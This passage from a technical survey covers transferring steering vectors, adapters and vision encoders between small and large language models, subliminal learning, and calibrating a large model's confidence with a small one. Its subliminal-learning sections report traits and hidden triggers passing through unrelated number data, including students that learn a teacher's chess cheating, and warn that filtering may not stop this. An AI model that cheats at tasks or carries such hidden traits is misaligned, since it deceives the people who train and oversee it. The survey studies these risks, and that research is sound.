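How much this matters depends on the length of $p$ relative to $A v$. If the experiments followed the formula, every vector carried to the 9B model had the same extra component, whatever behaviour it targeted. Steering with $p$ alone would show the effect of that component, but Bello and colleagues report no such test. Other work leaves out $p$. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, map steering vectors with the matrix only, and Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, points out that the offset cancels.

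### Steering Gemma 9B with vectors from Gemma 2B

Bello and colleagues first tried three features from the small model's sparse autoencoder: writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. When they transferred the dog feature to the 9B model, the model continued a sentence about confusion and new ideas with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!" and then mentioned fleas and obedience trials.

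One method mapped the small model's hidden states to the large model's, and the other mapped the autoencoder's feature strengths directly. The second steered better, as predicted, since it skips a step that can lose information. But it also has about seven times as many weights to fit, which might explain the advantage equally well.

The larger test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, and one that doesn't, $y^-$. The score, called propensity, is

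$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

At each strength $\alpha$, Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the mapped one, then correlated the two sets of scores across questions. The average correlation ranged from 0.73, for preferring immediate rewards, to 0.98, for believing that no humans are watching. They conclude that the mapped vectors work about as well as the large model's own, and a separate test on refusals supported this conclusion.

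High correlations can occur here without any transfer, however, because questions differ in how the model answers them without steering, and those differences appear in both sets of scores. At $\alpha = 0$ the two runs are identical, so the correlation is exactly 1. Even a useless vector could produce a high correlation at low strengths. Bello and colleagues also report mean squared differences between 0.005 and 0.096, which correspond to typical gaps of 0.07 to 0.31 in the propensity score. Those gaps are small only if steering moved the scores by much more. Subtracting each question's unsteered score first, or using a random vector as a control, would make the test much more informative.

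Chen and colleagues tested the same two models on something easier to count, the language of the reply. They built each vector from 100 pairs of matching texts in English and another language, taken from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They then set the hidden state's component along the vector to the level typical of that language, $\bar{z}$:

$$h' = h + (\bar{z} - h \cdot v)\, v, \qquad \|v\| = 1$$

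On 163 prompts that never asked for another language, adding mapped vectors had a clear average effect in making the model answer in the target language. The mapped vectors worked about as well as the large model's own for some languages and did almost nothing for others. Vectors for more common languages transferred better. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well than those for language.

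The same map does much worse when it has to transfer whole hidden states. Chen and colleagues ran text through the 2B model up to layer 20, mapped the hidden states into layer 33 of the 9B model, and ran the rest of that model's layers. The combined model had a perplexity of about 27 on web text, compared with 12 for the small model alone and 11 for the large one. By contrast, a combination of the two smallest GPT-2 models performed almost as well as the smaller one alone. So a map can transfer some directions well even if it is too poor to replace the large model's early layers.

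Steering vectors can also be transferred with less computation, without collecting hidden states. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map with no offset on the rows of the two models' output matrices, which line up closely within most model families. The map carried vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model, and in most cases their effect followed the same trend as that of the 8B model's own vector.

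### Why another group found affine maps unreliable

Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, studied the same problem independently. They reported mixed or negative results for affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder. Bello and colleagues describe this work as concurrent with their own but give no figures from it. They note that they trained their own map on general text, while Oozeer and colleagues trained theirs on the same data used to derive the steering vectors.

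The choice of data could explain much of the disagreement. Narrow data varies in few directions, and an affine map with millions of entries can fit those directions while remaining almost arbitrary in the others. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

A nonlinear map $f$ has no single matrix to apply to $v$. The change it predicts, $f(h + v) - f(h)$, depends on the starting hidden state $h$, so the same vector in the small model can map to different vectors in the large one.

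Vitenko's work on the newer Qwen3 family directly compares affine and nonlinear maps, though only for predicting hidden states. An affine map from the 1.7-billion-parameter model explained 43.7% of the variance in the 8-billion-parameter model's states and 50.0% in the 30-billion-parameter model's. Adding a nonlinear network raised these figures to 46.5% and 51.2%. At least in this family, with this much data, the relation between the two models' states does not seem to be mostly nonlinear.

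### Reusing vectors between sibling models without a map

Transfer can also go wrong for reasons other than translation. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026, first released in September 2025) moved vectors between models of the same size. The vectors needed no translation because the models in each pair had been fine-tuned from the same starting weights. They trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and then inserted the vectors unchanged into the other model. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in percent, for some of the pairs.

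| Receiving model | Vectors from | No vectors | Borrowed vectors | Own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | base version | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | Math version | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Math | Instruct version | 14.3 | 15.8 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Math version | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | base version | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 |
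| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, other prompt format | base version | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 |

Across the 14 pairings in the main comparison, the effect of borrowed vectors ranged from a small loss to 94% of the gain from the model's own vectors, with a median of about a third. Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions that make a model better at mathematics. The Llama results are a reason for more caution, because the borrowed vectors achieved 74% of the possible gain with one prompt format and none with another.

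Part of what transfers may be superficial. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5 Math 7B, it mainly made the answer begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three quarters of the improvement. The transferred vectors acted on every layer, so they probably did more than this, but a low starting score leaves plenty of room for such easy gains.

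### One direction, carried up to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko ran the largest test of transfer so far. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer and often check it repeatedly. Vitenko looked for a direction that makes a model continue with the solution instead of rechecking its work.

The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the hidden states of Qwen3 1.7B. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other rebuilds the state from the description. Vitenko took a single worked solution and found 35 points where the model was about to doubt itself. At each one, Vitenko replaced the part of the description that predicted what came next with a sentence predicting that the derivation would continue. Rebuilding a state from the edited and the original description and averaging the differences gave one direction, $N$. The software adds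 it at paragraph breaks, after the first 256 tokens, in proportion to the length of the current state:

$$h' = h + \alpha \|h\| N$$

Vitenko moved $N$ to a larger model by fitting an affine map on about 46,700 token positions, multiplying $N$ by the map's matrix and rescaling the result to length 1. The first three result columns below come from 400 questions in the MATH benchmark, and the last three from 128 mathematics competition problems. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points. The two largest models use only some of their parameters for each token.

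| Qwen3 model | α | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy before | MATH: change | Competition: tokens saved | Competition: accuracy before | Competition: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | 90.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | 50.0% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | 97.8% | −0.1 | 11.1% | 72.7% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | 99.0% | −0.6 | 11.6% | 76.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | 99.2% | −0.8 | 22.5% | 83.4% | −5.6 |

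The direction clearly works in models up to 138 times the size of the one it came from. The similarity of the savings on MATH is less remarkable, because Vitenko tuned for it. Among the steering strengths that kept accuracy on a separate set of development questions, Vitenko chose the one whose saving was closest to the small model's.

Controls support the view that $N$ itself is responsible. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 3.5 to 7.2% longer. Vitenko also built a standard mean-difference vector from states just before paragraphs beginning "Wait" and states before ordinary paragraphs. It saved 26.7% of tokens when built in the 8B model itself and 22.0% when built in the 1.7B model and mapped across. Because both versions were built the same way, comparing them gives the cleanest estimate of how much of the effect is lost in transfer, a little under a fifth. The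 mapped version did worse in the 30B model, where it failed the accuracy requirement at every strength on the development questions.

The losses on competition problems have a different cause. The direction was already harmful on hard problems before transfer, since the small model needed no map and still lost the most accuracy. In a separate test on the small model, steering left accuracy unchanged on the easiest MATH questions but lowered it by 8.2 points on the hardest. Hard problems probably need more of the checks that $N$ removes. Vitenko tried building the direction only from checks that had left a right answer unchanged, but it was almost identical to one built from checks that had corrected a wrong answer, with cosines of 0.98 to 0.99, so a single direction of this kind apparently can't distinguish the two kinds of check. Skipping the steering wherever a classifier predicted a useful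 check saved fewer tokens than skipping it at random places, and kept no more accuracy.

A plain instruction is also a strong alternative to steering. On the full GSM8K test, asking the 1.7B model to be concise shortened its output by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy. Steering shortened it by 45.8% but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Why the large model's states were harder to read

Vitenko also tried to use the small model's autoencoder to read the larger models' states. One map converts a large model's state into the small model's space, the autoencoder describes it in words and rebuilds it from the description, and a second map converts the rebuilt state back. Vitenko scored the reconstruction by the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average state.

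| What is rebuilt | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's state, through both maps and the text | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Large model's state, through both maps without the text | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Large model's state, from the small model's description of its own state | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The 1.7B model's autoencoder scored 0.63 on that model's own states. Relative to a perfect score, the maps alone lose 0.42 on the 8B model and 0.31 on the 30B, and turning the state into words and back loses a further 0.25 and 0.30. Vitenko nevertheless attributes most of the loss in the larger models to the text step.

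In the last row, perhaps the most discouraging, describing the small model's own state on the same text works nearly as well as describing the larger model's, so the descriptions contain little that is specific to the larger model. Vitenko checked this at places where the two models differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The differences between their descriptions correlated only weakly with the differences in behaviour (0.07 to 0.19).

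Steering can succeed where reading fails because it asks less of the map. Write the map's error on input $x$ as $e(x)$, so that $h_{\text{large}} = A\, h_{\text{small}} + p + e(x)$. For a mean-difference vector,

$$v_{\text{large}} = A\, v_{\text{small}} + \left(\bar{e}_p - \bar{e}_n\right)$$

where $\bar{e}_p$ and $\bar{e}_n$ are the average errors on the two sets of prompts. Errors that have nothing to do with the behaviour average out, even if they are large. A description of a single state gets no such help. The formula also shows when transfer should fail: when the map goes wrong in a way that depends on the behaviour itself, as it may for Chen and colleagues' rarer languages.

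### What remains to be done on the large model

Fitting the map between the two models on their hidden states requires running the large model on shared text and recording its hidden states, which outsiders can't do if they can reach the model only through a company's website. Fitting the map on the output matrices avoids the recording but still requires access to the weights.

Chen and colleagues chose layers by comparing correlations between them, while Vitenko used the same relative depth in both models, about 70%. In a small sweep of the 8B model, layers 22 to 30 behaved similarly and layer 18 was too weak, so the choice of layer matters but doesn't seem to need to be exact.

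The steering strength $\alpha$ needs the most care because its best value follows no clear rule across model sizes. In Vitenko's models, the best values were 1.00, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.50 in order of size. At $\alpha = 2$, 39% of the 235B model's answers to competition problems hit the token limit. Chen and colleagues' method avoids choosing $\alpha$ but requires measuring the typical level $\bar{z}$ again in the large model.

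For an ordinary mean-difference vector, transfer may be more work than computing the vector directly on the large model. Anyone who can record the large model's states can also run it on a few hundred contrasting prompts and subtract the averages, which takes far less computation than processing ten million tokens to fit a map. Transfer makes more sense when one map will serve many vectors, or when the vector takes a lot of work to make. Vitenko's autoencoder, for example, needed training on about 900,000 text positions, and the maps made it unnecessary to repeat that training for the larger models.

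## What shared layers, embeddings and starting weights contribute

An affine map translates between two models whose hidden states use different coordinates. Developers can avoid some of that translation by building the small model from parts of the large one. The benefit depends on what the two models share.

| Shared part | What it provides | Corrections that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Both models divide text at the same places and score the same list of tokens | Adding score offsets; fitting a map token by token |
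| Embedding matrix | Each token enters both models as the same vector | None by itself, though it gives a new small model a head start |
| Some layers | Hidden states have the same meaning up to that depth | Plugging in a component trained on the other model |
| Starting weights | Each weight in one model has a counterpart in the other | Moving weight changes or steering vectors without translation |

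A corrector that rewrites finished text doesn't need shared layers, embeddings or starting weights. Sharing only embeddings does little to align hidden states deeper in the network. The 3-layer detoxification model had copied embeddings, but its final hidden states still needed translation. Two models can share all their starting weights only if they have the same shape, so a smaller model can start with only some of the large model's weights.

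### Training a component on a cut-down copy

In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) wanted Llama models to answer questions about pictures. The usual method attaches a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors the language model can process like tokens, and then trains the whole system. Most of the training compute goes to the language model, which has up to 70 billion parameters, compared with about 400 million in the encoder. Yue and colleagues instead trained the encoder with a surrogate, a smaller model cut from the large one, and then attached the encoder to the full model.

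To decide which layers to cut, they applied the large model's output stage to the hidden states after every layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. They compared each layer's prediction with the final one:

$$\sum_t q^{\ell}_t \log \frac{q^{\ell}_t}{p_t}$$

Here $q^{\ell}_t$ is the probability that layer $\ell$'s state gives to the text's actual next token at position $t$, and $p_t$ is the probability after the last layer. They call the sum a KL divergence, though it covers only one token per position. When they plotted it for 300 text samples, the curves came together at a certain layer and then converged steadily on the final prediction. That layer is around 16 of 28 in the 3B Llama model, 17 of 32 in the 8B and 40 of 80 in the 70B. The stand-in keeps everything before that point and the last layer, and replaces the layers in between with a single trainable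 layer. This shrinks the 70B model to 37 billion parameters and the 3B model to about 2 billion.

The table gives accuracy in percent on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, and on the broader SEED-Bench.

| Stand-in used to train the encoder | POPE: in stand-in | POPE: in full model | SEED: in stand-in | SEED: in full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, late layers replaced | 70.4 | 80.1 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
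| 3B, early layers replaced | 63.2 | 2.7 | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| 3B, late layers replaced, early ones retrained | 84.4 | 22.3 | 59.8 | 40.7 |
| 8B, replaced from layer 12 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 26.9 | 50.7 |
| 8B, replaced from layer 17 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 55.4 | 56.1 |
| 70B, replaced from layer 40 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 64.2 | 64.1 |

When the stand-in kept the original early layers, its encoder scored almost as well in the full model as in the stand-in, and often better. Encoders trained directly on the full 3B and 8B models scored only 1 to 2 points higher on these tests. Retraining the early layers made the stand-in better at the task but ruined the transfer, because its hidden states had drifted from the full model's. The 8B stand-in cut from layer 12 did poorly on SEED-Bench, but its encoder worked fairly well in the full model. For this kind of transfer, matching the large model's early layers matters more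 than the stand-in's own ability.

Yue and colleagues compared the grafted system with ordinary training of the whole 70B language model. On an average of many tests, scaled from 0 to 1, the grafted system scored 0.626 with no further training, and ordinary training scored 0.654. Training the full model on 10% of the data after grafting raised the score to 0.661, and 20% raised it to 0.670. The 20% version took 19.17 hours on 128 processors, about 45% less than the 34.79 hours for ordinary training. Part of its higher score may come from the separate encoder stage, which ordinary training did not have. The main limitation is the size of the stand-in, which has 37 billion parameters, about half as many as its target.

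### Adapters trained on a pruned copy

The component can also be a change to the language model's own weights. *Offsite-Tuning* (2023) was an early example, designed for owners who do not want to give away their full model. The user receives the two bottom and two top layers to train, along with a compressed version of the middle layers. The owner then puts the four trained layers back into the full model. Of the compression methods the paper compares, dropping whole middle layers gave the best results once the trained layers were back in the full model. Training the compressed middle to imitate the original improved the results further.

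Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Train Small, Infer Large*, use a similar idea to save memory. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that an input $x$ produces $xW + xBA$. The adapter is small, but training it normally requires all of $W$ in memory. Their method, LoRAM, removes many of the weights, trains the adapter on what is left, fills the gaps in the adapter with zeros and adds it to the full model. For example, suppose pruning removes the third column of $W$:

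$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 1.4 & 3 \\ 0.1 & 4.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third column is left out of training but restored unchanged when the model is used. Before the adapter is trained, the model's publisher trains the pruned copy on about 105 million tokens of general text to bring it closer to the original. Skipping this step gave higher perplexity with every pruning method.

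Pruning and 4-bit storage together reduced the memory needed for the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by a factor of 12.84. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on OpenHermes or OpenOrca, two instruction datasets.

| Llama 2 model | GSM8K (OpenHermes) | GSM8K (OpenOrca) | Common sense (OpenHermes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no adapter | 52.0 | 52.0 | 68.7 |
| 13B, own adapter | 36.7 | 25.7 | 65.1 |
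| 70B, adapter from randomly pruned copy | 57.6 | 55.7 | 69.0 |
| 70B, adapter from selectively pruned copy | 57.2 | 54.4 | 69.1 |

The 70B model was already far ahead of the 13B model without an adapter, which accounts for much of the wide lead that Zhang and colleagues emphasise. The adapters added 2 to 6 points on school mathematics and almost nothing on common sense. Perplexity gives a better idea of how much is lost by moving an adapter. On text unlike the training data, the 70B model with a moved adapter scored between the 13B and 70B models with adapters trained directly on them, so the transfer works but loses some of the benefit. Much heavier pruning hurt the results, especially on code.

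### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, a system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the teacher continues lists of numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. A student trained from the same base model on these numbers, without the system prompt, often names the owl as its favourite animal.

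In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, the student's answers mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time. With a prompt that called it Qwen, they did so about 1% of the time, below the untrained model's 8.9%. The paper's title is too strong, however, because Feng and colleagues found that full training also transfers the trait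 if there is far more data. They also found that the reported weakness of very small adapters disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each size.

Behaviours can pass from teacher to student this way, as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task and trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names.

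### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a student and teacher that start from the same weights. Suppose learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs on some unrelated prompt for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs on that prompt then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

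$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \| J \Delta \|^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If $\Delta$ was a small training step towards the trait, the student's step also strengthens the trait or, at worst, has no effect on it.

In a model with two weights, the teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and the trait moves the teacher to (1, 2). If the output on a number prompt is the sum of the weights, the teacher's output is 3 and the student's is 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student moves by (0.3, 0.3), partly in the teacher's direction. If the student starts at (4, 0) instead, its output is 4, which is higher than the teacher's, so it moves by (−0.1, −0.1), away from the trait. Most of the difference between the two outputs then comes from the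 different starting point rather than the trait.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for a small image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits better than chance by matching a teacher's unrelated extra outputs on random noise. In the experiments, this required the student and teacher to have the same starting weights. The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. That may partly explain why methods that keep the student close to its starting weights strengthen the effect, although Feng and colleagues suggest that such methods favour simpler solutions.

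### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues had a similar result with a skill, counting letters. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then had it write answers to unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised a Qwen3.6 student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, trained on the same kind of data, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on counting brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill.

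One explanation is that the teacher's system prompt acts like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that adding a model's trait vector made its own trait-influenced text easier to predict. But OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, so learning the trait would not help an OLMo student predict them.

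*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. The most systematic test so far, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), contradicts this. Tang, Anand and Paulo varied what the teacher and student had in common, mostly using 160-million-parameter Pythia models. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did, and measured how much that probability rose in those students.

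| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

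Some transfer occurred in every case, far more than chance would produce, but most of the effect disappeared when the models differed. Shared starting weights helped in Pythia, but in OLMo models with a billion parameters they helped no more than shared training data did. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

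The pattern changed when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers. Transfer then occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in the main comparison. This method requires matching tokens, so for models from different families, Tang and colleagues used only the token IDs that represented the same text in both tokenizers.

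### A supervisor related to its target

The theorem applies to desirable and undesirable traits alike. Whatever makes a useful correction easy to transfer between related models can also make an unwanted preference easy to transfer, and filtering the training text for signs of that preference may not prevent this. The risk is greatest when a fine-tuned copy of a model writes training data for another copy. A stand-in made from parts of the large model also keeps many of its weights, so it could plausibly pass on traits in the same way, but there appears to be no published test of this.

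A separately trained smaller model from the same family is probably safer as a source of sampled text than as a source of probabilities. When students learned from full probabilities, the 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its animal preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Much of this signal may be easy to find. When training used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss stopped almost all transfer from the 160-million to the 410-million model, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

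Only methods that move weight changes or hidden states between models without translating them strictly require shared weights. Rewriting, score offsets and affine maps have all worked between models without shared weights. A common origin doesn't guarantee success either, since steering vectors transferred between sibling models gave mixed results. It is hard to say which shared part matters most, because models from different families usually differ in tokenizer, data and starting weights at once.

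## Estimating and correcting a large model's confidence with a small model

Some small models estimate how likely the large model's answer is to be right, without changing it. The user can then decide whether to rely on the answer, check it or pass the question to a person. This approach requires the two models to have much less in common than most of the other methods do, and some versions read only the large model's finished text.

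### Calibration error and temperature

To measure expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $N$ answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups of equal width. In each group $B_m$ they compare the share of answers that are right with the average confidence. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

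Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions, gives each chosen answer a probability of 90%, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall in one group, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

Temperature scaling fixes this by dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$. At 90% confidence, the logit of the chosen answer exceeds the other by ln 9, or about 2.20. At 70%, the gap would be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A temperature of 2.20/0.85, or about 2.6, therefore lowers the confidence to 70% and the ECE to zero, while the model still gets the same 70 answers right.

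With real data, confidence varies from question to question. Developers usually choose the $\tau$ that minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct answers on labelled questions. In the example, this loss is 0.76 at 90% confidence and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at 70%.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

After the correction, the model gives 70% confidence to all 100 answers, including the 30 wrong ones. The ECE is perfect, but the confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) point out in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* that reporting the overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer always gives a perfect ECE.

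A second measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

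A better estimator might give 90% confidence to 60 of the answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. The ECE would still be zero, but the AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.79. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.25 for the original 90% confidence, 0.21 for 70% on every answer and 0.15 for the better estimator.

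A single temperature could not achieve that last improvement. On two-choice questions, it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. With more choices, the ranking can change somewhat because the probabilities of the remaining options also matter, but the temperature still adds no information about which answers are wrong.

### Predicting a temperature without labels

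Temperature scaling needs correct answers for the task in question, and users often have none. Thermometer, the small network that Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, works without them. For each question $x_n$ in task $k$, the network $\psi_\theta$ reads the large model's final features $\phi(x_n)$ and produces a positive number. The average over the task is the predicted temperature:

$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{n=1}^{N_k} \psi_\theta(\phi(x_n))$$

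Training on other tasks, whose correct answers $y_n$ are known, looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_k \left[\, \sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n; \hat{\tau}_k) + \lambda \log p(\hat{\tau}_k) \right]$$

The first term favours temperatures that give the correct answers high probability. The second term, whose weight $\lambda$ is only 0.01, discourages extreme temperatures using a distribution that peaks at 1. (One equation in the paper subtracts the second term, but the training algorithm adds it, as here.) Running Thermometer slows the large model by about 0.5%.

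The table gives the average ECE on MMLU's 57 exam subjects, on 23 varied tasks from the BIG-bench collection, and on six reading-comprehension datasets. Thermometer was never trained on the task being tested. The last column is a best case, because it uses the test task's own labels.

| Large model and benchmark | Uncorrected | One temperature from other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature from own labels |
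|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, reading | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL 3B, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL 3B, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

Thermometer lowered calibration error in all 57 MMLU subjects for the Llama model. But a single temperature fitted on the other tasks, without a network, achieves more than three quarters of the same reduction on MMLU, and for the Llama model it matches Thermometer on BIG-bench. Ordinary temperature scaling also performs as well as Thermometer once a user has about thirty labelled questions from the new task.

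The reading tasks call for written answers and have no fixed list of options, so Shen and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was correct and calibrated the probability of "yes". They counted an answer as correct if it shared any word with the reference answer, which is a lenient test.

Shen and colleagues also tried the temperatures predicted from LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The 7B model reads the questions, Thermometer turns its features into a temperature, and the larger model's logits are divided by that number. They report that this improved the larger models' calibration, but they show the result only as a plot with one dot per MMLU subject. They give no average error for the 70B model, before or after, so it is hard to say how much its calibration improved.

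This kind of transfer depends on the two models being overconfident to a similar degree. Suppose a larger model also assigns 90% confidence to every answer but gets 80 of 100 questions right. A temperature of about 1.6 would correct its confidence. Using the smaller model's temperature of 2.6 instead lowers its confidence to 70%, so the larger model becomes underconfident and its ECE stays at 0.10.

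### Estimating confidence from text

Thermometer needs the large model's internal features and logits, which many companies don't provide. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduces APRICOT, a method for models that return only text. APRICOT fine-tunes DeBERTaV3, a small language model, to output a confidence score from a question and the large model's answer.

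The simplest training target would be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ulmer and colleagues instead grouped similar questions automatically and used the large model's accuracy within each group. For question $i$ in group $C(i)$, with predicted confidence $\hat{p}_i$, the loss is

$$\left( \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{|C(i)|} \sum_{j \in C(i)} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } j \text{ is right}] \right)^2$$

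If the large model gets four of five similar geography questions right, all five have a target of 0.8, including the one it got wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated in a similar way, but it groups answers by confidence instead of topic.

The table compares APRICOT with two other confidence estimates, the percentage the model gives when asked and the probability it assigned to its own answer. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and CoQA asks about a passage of text. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

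| Large model and dataset | Stated percentage | Probability of the answer | APRICOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.04 / 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.01 / 0.63 | 0.04 / 0.69 | 0.06 / 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.11 / 0.70 | 0.02 / 0.81 |

APRICOT has the highest AUROC in every row, though not always the lowest ECE. The third row shows why both measures are needed. GPT-3.5 got 85% of the TriviaQA questions right, and its stated confidence percentages were close to that level, so their ECE was almost zero, but they distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers.

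Group-based targets gave a lower ECE than right-or-wrong targets in all four cases, for example 0.09 instead of 0.16 for Vicuna on TriviaQA. They improved AUROC in two cases and made no difference in the other two.

Some of the paper's other figures for stated confidence look wrong. When Vicuna described its confidence in words on CoQA, the reported ECE was 0.00 and the Brier score was 0.45. Perfectly calibrated confidence can't have a Brier score above 0.25, so the two figures can't both be correct for the same set of answers.

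APRICOT performed fairly well even when given only the question, so it partly learns which kinds of question the large model often gets wrong. Adding the large model's answer to the input helped, and adding its written reasoning helped further. In the main experiments, the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that APRICOT may do worse on unfamiliar data.

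### Borrowing another model's probabilities

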